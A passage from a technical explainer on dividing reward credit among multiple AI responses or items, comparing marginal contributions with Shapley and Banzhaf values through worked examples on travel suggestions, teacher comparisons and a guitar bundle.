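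Fair shares don't necessarily lead to the best sets. Suppose 60% of travellers want a hike and 40% want a museum, and the policy independently draws two suggestions. If it suggests a hike with probability p, the expected credits are:

| Credit rule | Hike | Museum | Equal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.6(1 − p) | 0.4p | p = 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 − 0.3p | 0.2 + 0.2p | p = 0.8 |

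Training settles where each kind of suggestion receives the same average credit. With marginal contributions, 76% of travellers get at least one suggestion they want, which is the highest share that independent draws can achieve, compared with 72% with Shapley values. The difference arises when both suggestions are hikes. The Shapley value still splits the reward of 0.6 between them, while each hike's marginal contribution is zero because the other hike alone would earn the same reward.

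For K independent responses, the Shapley update is the gradient of V₁ + V₂/2 + … + V_K/K, where V_m is the expected reward of a set of m responses. The update therefore also trains the policy to do well with smaller sets than the user will see. This calculation doesn't directly apply to ShapE-GRPO, where the suggestions aren't independent because the model can read earlier ones before writing the next.

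Shapley values also require a score for every subset. Ai and colleagues can use a shortcut because their set reward is a maximum, but a general reward model would have to score all 127 non-empty subsets of a seven-product bundle. Some of those subsets would be single products or pairs, which are smaller than the real baskets in RecoAtlas, which contain three to seven products.

### Credit from comparisons between sets

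Judges who compare sets don't supply a score for each subset. Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, build the scores from the comparisons. If f(S, T) measures how strongly the judges prefer set S to set T, the worth of S is

F(S) = Σ [f(S, T) − f(T, S)]

where the sum runs over all sets T. An analyst can then calculate Shapley values from F, or Banzhaf values, which average an item's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset of the other items. Bubboloni and Moretti prove that Banzhaf values rank items by the average worth of the sets that contain them. Shapley values correspond to a weighted average in which the weight depends on the size of the set.

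In one of their examples, five teachers prefer student 1 to the pair of students 2 and 3, three prefer the pair, and one prefers students 2 and 3 to students 1 and 2. The Shapley values of students 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, −2/3 and −1/6. Student 3 ranks above student 2 only because of that one teacher.

The formula counts every missing comparison as a tie. This makes it easy to use with incomplete data, but the resulting credit depends on which sets the judges happened to compare.

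An analyst can apply the method to responses a, b, c and d from the earlier sections by setting f(S, T) to half the log-odds that S beats T. The log-odds are halved because they change sign when the sets are swapped, so the formula counts each lead twice. When ab leads cd by 1.6 in log-odds, ac leads bd by 0.8, and ad ties with bc, the Banzhaf values are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, which are the true scores. If judges never compared ac with bd, a and b would both receive 0.4, just as if ac and bd had tied.

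With the extra 1.0 for having b and c together, the Banzhaf values become 0.35, 0.45, 0.05 and −0.85. The misleading additive fit, which put b above a, gave the same numbers. The Shapley values are two-thirds as large and give the same order. This is a reasonable division of credit, because b helped its groups more than a did, but it is the wrong ranking for choosing a single response.

### Why credit differs from an item's own value

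Suppose a guitar is worth 6 to a new player, a strap alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 10. The table shows the credit each item receives, with and without a second, identical guitar that adds no value to the bundle.

| Bundle and rule | Each guitar | Strap |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar and strap, marginal contribution | 10 | 4 |
| Guitar and strap, Shapley value | 8 | 2 |
| Two guitars and strap, marginal contribution | 0 | 4 |
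| Two guitars and strap, Shapley value | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The guitar on its own is worth 6 throughout, but none of these rules gives it a credit of 6. They all would if the bundle's value were the sum of its products' values, because each product would then add the same amount to any set.

A marginal contribution compares the actual set with the same set minus one item, so it assumes that everything else stays in place. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the items could be added, including orders in which the strap comes before the guitar. Neither rule can correct a mistake in the joint score, so if the reward model overvalues a pair, both items receive too much credit.

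Credit also changes as the policy learns. In the travel example, a hike's expected marginal contribution is 0.6 when the policy never suggests hikes and zero when it suggests only hikes, so training has to recalculate credit from each new batch of responses. A developer who saved the credits and used them as labels for a single-response reward model would train it to predict how useful each response was alongside an old policy's other responses. Estimating what a response is worth alone still requires judgments of single responses, or a model of how responses interact and data that can separate those interactions from each response's own value.
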